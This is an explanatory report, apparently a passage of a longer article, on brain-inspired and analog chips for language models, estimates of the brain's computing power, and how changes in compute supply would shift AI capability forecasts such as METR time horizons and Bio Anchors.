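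Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, mostly avoid the problem. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, an existing transformer, replaced its attention with kinds that need less computation, and trained it further on about 150 billion tokens, around 2% of what training a comparable model from scratch requires. Their neurons have no leak. During training, each neuron turns its signal into a whole number in a single step. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a signal of 1.6 becomes 3. A GPU uses the 3 as an ordinary number, and a neuromorphic chip could send it as three spikes. This makes training much easier, but the resulting model is very similar to an ordinary one with rounded signals.

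The team trained two models this way, with 7 billion and 76 billion weights, on hundreds of conventional C550 GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. The smaller model begins to answer a 4-million-token prompt more than 100 times sooner than a standard transformer, but this speedup was achieved on GPUs and comes from attention that needs less computation, not from the spikes. The spikes could help on an event-driven chip, which could skip the roughly 69% of places where a spike could occur but doesn't. The team presents the models as a guide for designing such chips.

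The 2026 successor has 5 billion weights and needed less than 7,000 hours of GPU time on Nvidia A100s. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report in *SpikingBrain2.0* that it recovers over 95% of the general benchmark performance of Qwen3-4B, the model they started from. Switching to spikes lowers performance by another 0.69%. In simulation, a neuromorphic circuit using these spikes drew 46% to 48% less power than one using ordinary 8-bit numbers. This saving would be useful, but engineers often achieve savings of this size by other means, such as using fewer bits.

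### Attention in memory that leaks

Each user's stored context has to be read separately even when requests are batched, so attention is a natural target for in-memory computing. For every earlier token, a transformer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. It compares a new token's query with all the keys, and the better a key matches, the more its value contributes to the result. *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (2024) proposes keeping the keys in one grid of analog cells and the values in another, so that the multiplications by keys and values happen where those numbers are stored.

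Each cell stores its number as charge on a capacitor, which can be rewritten quickly as the conversation goes on. But the charge leaks with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, so the fraction left after t milliseconds is e^(−t/5). At NorthPole's speed of one token per millisecond, a stored key would keep 82% of its charge after one token and 14% after ten. To keep 90% over 1,000 tokens, the model would have to generate a token every half a microsecond, or the hardware would have to keep refreshing the cells. Cells made with a different kind of transistor can hold their charge for orders of magnitude longer.

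The design still needs a converter to write each number and a digital counter to read the result. It is also a proposal only for attention, so the savings would not extend to the rest of the language model. If attention took a third of the running time and became instantaneous, the whole model would run 1.5 times as fast. The gain would be larger for long conversations, where attention takes up more of the work.

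Model weights don't change during use, so they suit phase-change memory, which keeps its contents without power. Each cell stores a number as its conductance, which depends on how much of its material is crystalline and how much is disordered. But conductance varies between cells and drifts over time. For example, a column of two cells with conductances of 1 and 2 microsiemens and inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts should produce 0.5 microamps. If the conductances drift to 0.9 and 1.6, the column produces 0.41. If both cells had lost the same proportion of their conductance, multiplying the result by one number would correct it. But they have lost 10% and 20%, so no single correction works for all inputs.

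Reading more precisely helps, but it uses more energy. IBM's 64-grid phase-change chip performs 9.76 trillion operations per joule in its fast mode and 2.48 trillion in its precise mode, according to Katti and colleagues. The H100 performs 5.65 trillion, so the analog chip is more efficient only in its less precise mode. Katti and colleagues consider the variation between devices and the small number of weights per chip to be bigger problems for this chip than the energy its converters use.

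### 478 times faster at one task

In July 2026, researchers from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a chip that was 50 to 478 times faster than systems using Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. *China unveils memristor chip for real-time neural dynamics* (Yu, 2026) describes it as a phase-change chip. According to *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026), it can reconstruct the folded surface of a brain in less than half a second. The team hopes it will help surgeons navigate during operations and help doctors screen for Alzheimer's disease.

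The result was peer-reviewed and published in *Science*, and there is no reason to doubt it, but we can't learn much about general AI from it. The chip can store and run its neural network in a single memory array because the network is small and does one job. A language model has far too many weights to fit in that array, and if the rest were kept in ordinary memory, the chip would again have to fetch them from there.

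Even with enough room, speeding up one kind of operation helps only as much as a program uses it. If that operation takes up a share p of the running time and becomes s times faster, the whole program becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times faster. With s = 478 and p = 0.5, the program runs just under twice as fast. To gain a factor of 100, the chip would have to take over more than 99% of the work. Surface reconstruction may come close to that, but a language model also has to handle attention, normalization and communication between chips.

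### Fitting a trillion weights

Katti and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has more than a trillion weights. Developers rarely publish the sizes of newer frontier models, so GPT-4 is a rough guide to their scale.

| Model | Weights | GPT-4 is larger by at least | Ran on | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without multiplication | 370 million | 2,700 times | 24 Loihi 2 chips | Measured against a Jetson with one user |
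| IBM, 2024 | 3 billion | 330 times | 16 NorthPole chips | Measured on NorthPole, with fixed power figures for the GPUs |
| IBM, 2025 | 8 billion | 125 times | 84 NorthPole chips | Power measured, but not compared with a GPU |
| SpikingBrain | 7 and 76 billion | 140 and 13 times | GPUs | Not measured on a neuromorphic chip |
| SpikingBrain2.0 | 5 billion | 200 times | GPUs | Simulated |

The language models that have run on brain-inspired chips are among the smallest. This is hard to change because the on-chip memory that saves these chips energy takes up a lot of silicon. A NorthPole chip has 224 megabytes of on-chip memory, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory next to the processor.

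DeBole and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would need 440 NorthPole cards in two racks. At 4 bits each, its 120 billion weights take up about 60 gigabytes, which would fit on one H100. With the same number of weights per NorthPole card, a trillion-weight model would need about 3,700 cards, or 13 racks. On Loihi 2, with as many weights per chip as the 370-million-weight model, the trillion-weight model would need 65,000 chips, or 56 machines the size of Hala Point.

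This doesn't rule the chips out, because large AI services already use many thousands of GPUs. But a GPU system can start with a few chips and add more as users arrive, while a NorthPole system needs enough chips to hold the whole model before it can serve anyone. It is worthwhile only if there is enough work to keep all those chips busy.

### Software, investment and the datacentre

Developers can run most new models on a GPU within days because the software already exists. To run the 370-million-weight model on Loihi 2, researchers had to program its neurons in low-level code. The chip had no ready-made way to calculate a square root, so they wrote one that looks up a first guess in a table of 24 values and then improves it in five steps. Adding up the squares of a layer's signals takes one line of code on a GPU, but on Loihi 2 they had to create special neurons connected to all the others.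 Katti and colleagues also list immature software among the main obstacles for digital spiking chips, along with difficult training and a shortage of commercial tasks that suit spikes.

Few products have come out of this work. IBM has connected NorthPole to watsonx, its commercial AI platform, but still called the system a research prototype in late 2025. Chip manufacturers such as TSMC sell phase-change and similar memories, but most of these store only one bit per cell, while analog computing needs many levels per cell.

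Investors are more optimistic. In December 2025, Unconventional AI raised $475 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion. The chip and AI entrepreneur Naveen Rao had started the company that year, and it had no product yet, so investors were betting on its idea. It wants to build computers that approach the energy efficiency of a brain by using the physics of their circuits to do the calculation.

There is a reasonable case that the obstacles will be overcome. Model designers are already moving towards what these chips need, such as weights with few bits, memories of fixed size and signals that are mostly zero. The SpikingBrain papers showed that converting an existing model can take little training. GPUs cannot easily exploit scattered zeros, because their threads work in lockstep and they read memory in long continuous blocks, so a chip that skips zeros could benefit more than GPUs as models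 become sparser. NorthPole already runs in ordinary air-cooled servers and is made with chip technology several generations old.

Katti and colleagues nevertheless think datacentres are unlikely to install racks of neuromorphic chips alongside Nvidia's GPUs in the near term, because the field lacks the hardware volume, the software and the ability to batch. NorthPole, which is missing from their table of processors, partly overcomes the batching problem, since it served 28 users at once and did so efficiently with the smaller model. But it doesn't solve the lack of volume or software, and its efficiency fell sharply with a model of only 8 billion weights.

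DeBole and colleagues expect businesses to rely increasingly on models with fewer than 10 billion weights. If they are right, datacentres could become a market for chips like NorthPole even if those chips never run a frontier model.

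## The human brain at 20 watts: does advanced AI need brain-like hardware?

The language models that have run on brain-inspired chips are tiny by frontier standards, but some people think AI will need such chips in the end. The argument usually goes something like this:

1. The human brain does a huge amount of computing on about 20 watts.
2. AI that matches people at mental work will need at least as much computing.
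3. Conventional chips cannot get anywhere near the brain's efficiency.
4. So AI that matches people will need brain-like hardware.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if the premises are true, because AI doesn't have to run on 20 watts. A brain has to fit in a skull and run on what a person eats, but a datacentre can use kilowatts for a single AI worker if the work is worth more than the electricity costs. The size of the efficiency gap therefore matters, and it depends on how much computing a brain does.

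### Counting spikes

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asks how much computing power would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts on the question. He measures computing power in FLOP/s, the number of additions, multiplications and similar operations a computer performs each second.

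His main method counts signals. Carlsmith's own summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), starts from 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and assumes that a neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. He allows 1 FLOP for each arrival, enough to add a weight, and up to 100 in case synapses do something more complicated:

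low end: 10^13 arrivals × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

high end: 10^15 arrivals × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith also allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. For 10^11 neurons, this again gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He guesses that learning and the brain's slower chemical signals would not add much.

Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computing power from a task that part of it performs. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. If this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, and a classifier as good as a person would need 100 times the computing, then the estimate for the whole brain is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up".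 A similar estimate based on neural networks that imitate the retina gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, though he trusts it less.

Landauer's principle provides a looser check. Erasing one bit of information releases at least k·T·ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A machine running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Several of the experts thought matching a brain would take far fewer FLOP/s than that, though the figure isn't a strict ceiling because the brain may not be doing anything like FLOPs.

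Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and he puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10%. He also says the science is far from settled.

### Bricks and steel

At the H100's quoted efficiency of 5.65 trillion operations per joule, 10^13 operations a second take 1.8 watts, 10^15 take about 177 watts, and 10^17 take 17.7 kilowatts. On the brain's 20 watts, the H100 would perform about 1.1 × 10^14 operations a second. The claim that the brain is far more efficient than a GPU therefore assumes that the brain performs many more operations than that, and Carlsmith's range extends well below this figure as well as above it.

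The comparison also measures two different processes in the same unit. An operation on a chip adds or multiplies two numbers of a fixed length. A spike in a brain releases chemicals that change another cell's voltage, and counting this as 1 to 100 FLOP is a modelling choice. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge. You can work out how many bricks it would take to carry the same traffic, but that number doesn't describe anything in the steel bridge itself.

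Even on one chip, the energy used per operation depends on the type of operation. The 5.65 figure is a peak for 8-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip half the weights because they are zero. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the H100 about 1.4 trillion operations per joule with 16-bit numbers and no skipping. At that rate, 10^15 operations a second take about 700 watts, the full power of one GPU.

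There are also different ways to count the brain's power use. Katti and colleagues report that the cortex's grey matter uses about 3 of the brain's 17 to 20 watts, of which 1.67 go to communication and only about 0.05 to computing. Counting only the 0.05 watts makes the brain look 400 times more efficient than counting all 20. It seems fairer to compare a whole brain with a whole chip. By these figures, the brain also seems to spend far more energy moving signals than computing with them, as a GPU does.

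Comparisons in FLOP/s leave out memory, where the brain's lead may be largest. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses takes 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. Those chips would draw about 875 kilowatts at full power, even though a single H100 could do 10^15 operations a second. Counting memory makes brain-like hardware look much better, but only if the AI needs to store as many numbers as the brain has synapses.

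### Does AI need as much as a brain?

Carlsmith's estimate doesn't show that advanced AI needs as much computing power as he estimates would be enough to match the brain. If 100,000 bricks are enough to copy an old bridge, a better design might still use half as many. Evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch, and it had to work with slow cells, limited energy and limited volume. Carlsmith finds the arguments that less computing power than his range would be enough more convincing than the arguments that AI would need more. But the AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources.

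Today's models are some evidence that AI can do a lot with fewer weights than the brain has synapses. GPT-4 is estimated to have about a trillion weights, which is about 1% of the low estimate for the brain's synapses. A model of that size that does one multiplication and one addition with each weight for every token, and writes 50 tokens a second, performs 10^14 operations a second, near the lower end of Carlsmith's range. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 article on the science and forecasting blog Astral Codex Ten, described AI as handling tasks that take people hours and approaching those that take a day. This doesn't prove that the cognitive milestone needs less computing than a brain, since nobody has reached it yet, but it is hard to maintain that AI must match the brain in every respect before it can do difficult mental work.

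### How efficient conventional chips could become

Katti and colleagues put the minimum energy for conventional chips at about 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). If so, the H100, at 177 femtojoules, has almost reached it. They credit the figure partly to Ho and colleagues, whose own limit is only 0.21 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation. Ho and colleagues assume that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so their limit for a 16-bit operation is 16 times higher, or about 3.4 femtojoules. They also give a figure of about 150 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, but this is the energy used by present-day chips.

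They reach this limit by adding the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

E = Q · N + C · L · N · V²

Q is the heat from one switch, N the number of switches per operation, C the capacitance of a metre of wire, L the length of wire per switch, and V the voltage. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at once, so N could be as low as 30. Control circuits could raise it to 3,000. The range used for Q starts about ten times above Landauer's minimum, because a transistor that barely holds its state makes too many errors.

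At the midpoint of every range on a logarithmic scale, switching uses about 0.05 femtojoules and the wires use about the same, so E is roughly 0.1 femtojoules. When Ho and colleagues drew values at random from all the ranges, the typical result was twice that, because a high value for either switching or the wires dominates the sum. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five in either direction.

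| Efficiency assumed | Energy per operation | Power for 10^13 a second | For 10^15 | For 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, no skipping | 700 fJ | 7 W | 700 W | 70 kW |
| H100, quoted peak | 177 fJ | 1.8 W | 177 W | 17.7 kW |
| Floor cited by Katti and colleagues | 100 fJ | 1 W | 100 W | 10 kW |
| Ho and colleagues' limit, 16-bit | 3.4 fJ | 0.03 W | 3.4 W | 340 W |
| Ho and colleagues' limit, 4-bit | 0.21 fJ | 0.002 W | 0.2 W | 21 W |

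Ho and colleagues' limit implies that a conventional chip could do 10^15 operations a second on less power than a brain uses. This bound is optimistic because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, while fetching a single bit from external memory takes about 5,000 femtojoules today. A chip that had to fetch a new 4-bit weight for every operation would use nearly 100,000 times as much energy on fetching as the limit gives for the operation itself. The limit therefore shows that arithmetic won't stop conventional chips from matching the brain's efficiency, so the real argument for brain-like designs is the energy needed to access memory. The limit doesn't apply to in-memory and analog computing, which fall outside Ho and colleagues' definition of a conventional chip.

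Progress towards the limit has slowed. Computing per joule doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. For GPUs working with 32-bit numbers, Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years over the 15 years to 2023. If that pace continues from the H100's release in 2022, the 177 watts for 10^15 operations will fall to 20 in about 2031, and the 700 watts in about 2036. Conventional chips would reach the 16-bit limit in the early 2040s. Katti and colleagues think the trend is already flattening and that further gains will require new devices and materials. However, the 32-bit trend excludes efficiency gains from using fewer bits.

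In a datacentre, it would not matter much if chips never got down to 20 watts, because the chips cost more than the electricity. At the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that American industry paid in 2023, 177 watts cost less than 2 cents an hour and 17.7 kilowatts cost $1.77. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years, so an equally expensive chip that used no electricity would cut the total by only 9%. Assuming the chips always run at their quoted peak, an AI worker at the top of Carlsmith's range would need 25 H100s, or about $17 an hour in hardware. Power can still limit AI if utilities can't connect it fast enough, which the next section covers. The difference between 20 and 700 watts also matters for a robot that carries its own battery and can't rely on a datacentre.

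### Emulating a brain

Copying a brain is much harder than matching its abilities, because an emulation has to reproduce the brain's workings, neuron by neuron or in finer detail, while an AI system only has to produce equally good answers. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates of the computing power needed for emulation, as listed by Carlsmith, depend on the level of detail. They run from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons, through 10^18 for a spiking network and 10^25 for a model that includes the cells' metabolism, to 10^43 for one that follows single molecules. Most people at a workshop on the subject thought the right level lay between 10^18 and 10^25, which would take between 177 kilowatts and 1.8 billion kilowatts on H100s.

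In a March 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Mishra (2026), in *The Dimensionality Gap*, argues that GPUs are structurally mismatched to this job. Part of the problem is wiring. The brain's connections run in three dimensions and a chip is nearly flat. If you cut a network of N units in half, the number of connections that can cross the cut grows as N^(2/3) in three dimensions but only as N^(1/2) in two. The ratio is N^(1/6), about 66 for the brain's 86 billion neurons. (The preprint gives 660, apparently an arithmetic slip, which makes its estimate of the extra traffic ten times too high.)

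Memory is a more concrete problem. Each time a neuron fires, the computer has to update the 7,000 or so neurons it connects to, and each update moves at least 8 bytes:

86 billion neurons × 1 spike a second × 7,000 × 8 bytes = 4.8 × 10^15 bytes a second

This is about 1,400 times what an H100's memory can deliver. The updates are also scattered across memory, and GPUs read scattered data at 1% to 10% of their top speed.

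Mishra's preprint overestimates the energy an H100 uses for arithmetic. It assumes 60 picojoules per 16-bit operation, which comes from dividing the chip's 700 watts by 10^13 operations a second. Ho and colleagues give about 10^15 operations a second, so the right figure is about 0.7 picojoules, and the arithmetic for 10^14 synaptic operations a second would take 70 watts instead of 6 kilowatts. But moving 64 bits for each operation, at the 3.44 picojoules per bit of HBM3e memory, would still take 22 kilowatts, more than a thousand times what the brain uses. A machine that kept each synapse's weight next to its neuron could avoid much of this, so there is a good argument for using brain-like hardware to emulate a brain.

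The preprint proposes stacking layers of neuromorphic circuits and connecting them with light, with a target of a billion neurons on at most 500 watts. Matching the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take 86 such machines. At that upper limit, they would draw 43 kilowatts, which is no better than the corrected figure for GPUs. Mishra describes the design as a research direction and concedes that 10,000 to a million GPUs could emulate a brain by brute force. AI companies already have clusters at the lower end of that range.

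This applies only to AI that is a copy of a brain. Mishra denies claiming that current deep learning is on the wrong track, and accepts that transformers' abilities "may not require brain-like hardware".

Hardware is also probably not what holds emulation back. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Any laptop could simulate 302 simple neurons. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, because a wiring map leaves out much of what the cells do.

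### The brain as a yardstick for forecasts

Forecasters have also used the brain to guess how much computing AI will need on any kind of chip. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, did this in a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors. She forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

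Running an AI system takes far less computing than training it. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier whose training took a billion times as much computing as classifying one image. Cotra therefore started from estimates of the brain's FLOP/s and worked out how much training a model of that size might need. The answer depended on whether the model had to learn tasks that take seconds, weeks or years. She also considered other estimates, such as one based on all the computing done by animal brains over evolution, and took a weighted average.

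She then compared this requirement with the computing that a developer could afford each year, which *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks down as

effective computing = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic progress

Cotra expected the number of operations chips perform per dollar to double every 2.5 years. She could see how it might grow 144-fold in about 20 years: 3-fold from better transistors, 6-fold from designs specialised for AI, and 8-fold from cheaper production. None of these gains requires brain-like hardware. Her best guess for the arrival of transformative AI had a median of 2050, with an 18% chance by 2036, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. Her more aggressive forecast had a median of 2040, and her more conservative one had a median of 2090.

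By 2026 the 2050 date looked too late to most forecasters, and Cotra herself had moved hers to 2040 by 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten, the date was too late mainly because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. She had assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, but later data from the research group Epoch suggested 200%. She had relied largely on a study of how much less computing it took to match an image classifier from 2012. That was an easy task by then, and progress on hard tasks turned out to be much faster. She had acknowledged that this was the part of the model she had researched least.

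Altogether, effective computing grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold or so forecast in her model and in Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to it. If the gap in 2020 was a factor of 10^12, as the blog suggests, 3.6-fold growth would close it in about 22 years and 10.7-fold growth in about 12. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model in 2025, its projected date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

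The brain estimate has held up better than the forecast date, or at least nothing has refuted it. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the anchor based on a human brain that learns tasks lasting hours to days barely changes the forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, had objected that some new method would make such calculations irrelevant, but none had done so as of early 2026. However, nobody can check how much computing human-level AI takes until someone builds it, and the 2030 date is also a forecast.

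Fast growth in computing also makes it less important to know exactly how much computing a brain does. If the training requirement rises in proportion to the brain's FLOP/s, moving from the bottom of Carlsmith's range to the top multiplies the requirement by 10,000. That delays the forecast date by about seven years if computing grows 3.6-fold a year, and by about four if it grows 10.7-fold. The delay could be twice as long if a bigger model also needs proportionally more training data, and longer still if growth slows.

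## How a change in computing supply would move AI forecasts

Any forecast based on computing power has to assume how fast that power will grow. A chip shortage would make the forecast date later, and a brain-like chip that made computing plentiful would make it earlier. A few models estimate the size of these shifts, mostly for the cognitive milestone, because they measure AI by tasks done on a computer.

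### From compute to task length

The research group METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, the length of software task (in the time a skilled person would need) that an agent completes at a stated success rate. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months, while the computing that developers used also grew exponentially. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to the first trend if the second one slowed. Their model starts with two equations:

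Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, and C is the training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. A is the quality of the algorithms, and doubling it lets a training run achieve what used to take twice the compute. F can be any smooth function that turns this effective compute into a task length. In the second equation, algorithms improve faster when developers spend more compute E on experiments, but when β is above zero, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last.

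Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a developer's research compute, C and E grow together, and the time horizon follows them:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

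Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The researchers estimate it at 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. An earlier estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95, which makes the whole multiplier 0.89. That fits OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when its compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate.

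The forecast doesn't need the exact multiplier, only that it stays constant. Then halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. (Growth here is logarithmic, so half of fourfold growth a year is twofold growth.)

To test whether ε is constant, the researchers used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose developers applied the same algorithms at several sizes. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they corrected for runs that used compute inefficiently. However, the lines flatten slightly at the upper end, and the test covered only two families. The researchers don't consider it decisive.

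### The slowdown and its delays

Whitfill and colleagues based their scenario on OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported. Compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. After 2030 it keeps growing at the 2029–30 rate. They assume that the number of operations a dollar buys will keep rising as it did from 2018 to 2025.

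| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the work towards them falls after it starts. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due then would not move, one due in 2029 would slip to 2030, and one due in 2032 would slip to 2036. Going from one-week to one-month tasks takes about two doublings, which is 14 months on the old trend and roughly two years longer than that in OpenAI's scenario. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% also lengthens the delay, since AI reaches any given task length later at the higher success rate.

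The researchers also tried a version in which ε falls as compute grows, which fits their data slightly better. In that version, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven. The table may therefore understate the effect of a slowdown, and its estimates should have wide error bars because a small change in the curve can more than triple them.

The starting trend has changed too. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) put the current doubling time of the time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% success around the end of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would hardly delay this milestone. But in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the horizon can grow faster for long only if compute does too. If compute growth hasn't sped up as much as horizon growth, some factor outside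 the model is contributing.

### If AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments limit progress in algorithms, so more or better researchers, human or artificial, would not speed it up. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms, becomes better at research, and then improves them even faster, without more chips. The researchers acknowledge that their forecast holds only until such a loop starts.

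The assumption matters most if compute stops growing. Under their rule, algorithmic progress then falls to zero in the long run, though the second equation makes the decline gradual. With β = 1 and algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year when compute freezes, the pace would fall to about 1.7-fold a year after one year and 1.3-fold after three. With a software-only loop, the pace would rise instead.

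Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, and if that continued, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI workers could multiply much faster. Under the same equation, if research labour grew tenfold a year and compute fourfold, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by only 28%. The true effect would be larger, because AI workers run on chips and a shortage would also limit their number.

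Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In findings released in November 2026, they estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though they would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

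METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The redaction is unfortunate because that analysis would help most in judging Whitfill and colleagues' assumption. Naam gives a reason for caution in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which reports that the length of task AI could handle at 80% success in OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

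Leaving AI labour out of the model looks harder to defend than it did in 2025. But even if AI has doubled the pace, it might not be able to keep that up on a fixed stock of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason why it might fail: many algorithmic advances have paid off mainly in large training runs. In an extreme example, better algorithms raise capability in proportion, but only until A reaches the amount of training compute T:

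capability = T × min(A, T)

With T = 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer has more compute. The real limit is probably less strict, and AI with fixed compute might look for algorithms that suit small runs, as university researchers already do.

### Ten times less compute

A 2026 analysis studied a much harsher shock using a modified version of the AI Futures Model, which Lifland and his colleagues use for their forecasts. Unlike Whitfill and colleagues' model, this one includes AI researchers. The analysis compared a company whose compute stops growing with one that also loses 90% of its research compute. The second company progressed about six times more slowly in the median case, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

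The slowdown starts out tenfold, because training runs at a tenth of its former speed. But the company keeps the models it has already trained, and it keeps finding better algorithms, if more slowly. By the time it reaches a given capability, it has had longer to look for them, so it needs less compute to get there. Once this effect has settled, the slowdown is

N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

where r is the factor by which research effort falls, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The model's developers surveyed AI researchers and settled on r of about 2.5 for a tenfold change in experiment compute. With β = 1, the slowdown is then fivefold, and with β = 2 it is 6.3-fold. If ideas never got harder to find, it would be only 2.5-fold. If they got harder so fast that the extra time was no use, it would be the full tenfold.

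*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of the final stretch of AI development, implies a smaller effect. Its pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so cutting compute tenfold slows progress by a factor of 3.2. In the model, AI takes about 18 months to go from being able to automate coding to surpassing top human experts in every field. Over that period, AI's growing skill makes research ten times as fast on the same compute, while extra compute speeds it up less than threefold.

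The effect also depends on when the shock comes. In one run of the AI Futures Model, AI companies reach Automated Coder in 2030 by default, meaning that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Freezing compute at the start of 2027 delayed this to 2039, but freezing it at the start of 2029 delayed it only to March 2031, because by then the company already had most of the compute it needed. The 2030 default now looks late by this group's own standards, since Lifland and colleagues expect an AI to outperform the best human research teams in 2027.

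### Ten times more compute

A successful neuromorphic chip would be the opposite kind of shock. Suppose it could train and run frontier models, which no such chip can do today, and that it gave ten times as much computing for the same money. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If every developer's hardware improved tenfold overnight, the gain would be worth

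ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years of growth

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the chip would bring every later milestone forward by 1.4 years, because the extra experiments would also improve the algorithms. If the chip had no effect on algorithms, it would bring milestones forward by less, since progress also depends on algorithms. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that algorithms improve between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. At those rates, the chip would bring milestones forward by only 10 months and 5 months, respectively.

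A better chip would help more when compute grows slowly, as in the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues describe. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, so a tenfold gain from the chip would equal 1.7 years of growth. If growth fell to twofold a year, the same gain would equal 3.3 years.

Operators would replace their hardware gradually, though. If the new chips replace a share a of existing capacity, total compute rises by a factor of 1 + 9a. The table shows how this and other limits, each taken separately, would change the 1.4-year figure.

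| Case | Gain in compute | Time gained at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| All hardware at once | 10 times | 1.4 years |
| Half of all hardware | 5.5 times | 1.1 years |
| A tenth of all hardware | 1.9 times | 5 months |
| Each chip takes four times the silicon, and factories are full | 2.5 times | 7 months |
| Chips only run models, which had occupied half the GPUs | 2 times | 5 months |

Silicon area matters because a factory can process only a limited number of wafers. Memory takes up so much of the area of brain-like chips that they may offer a much smaller gain per wafer than per chip.

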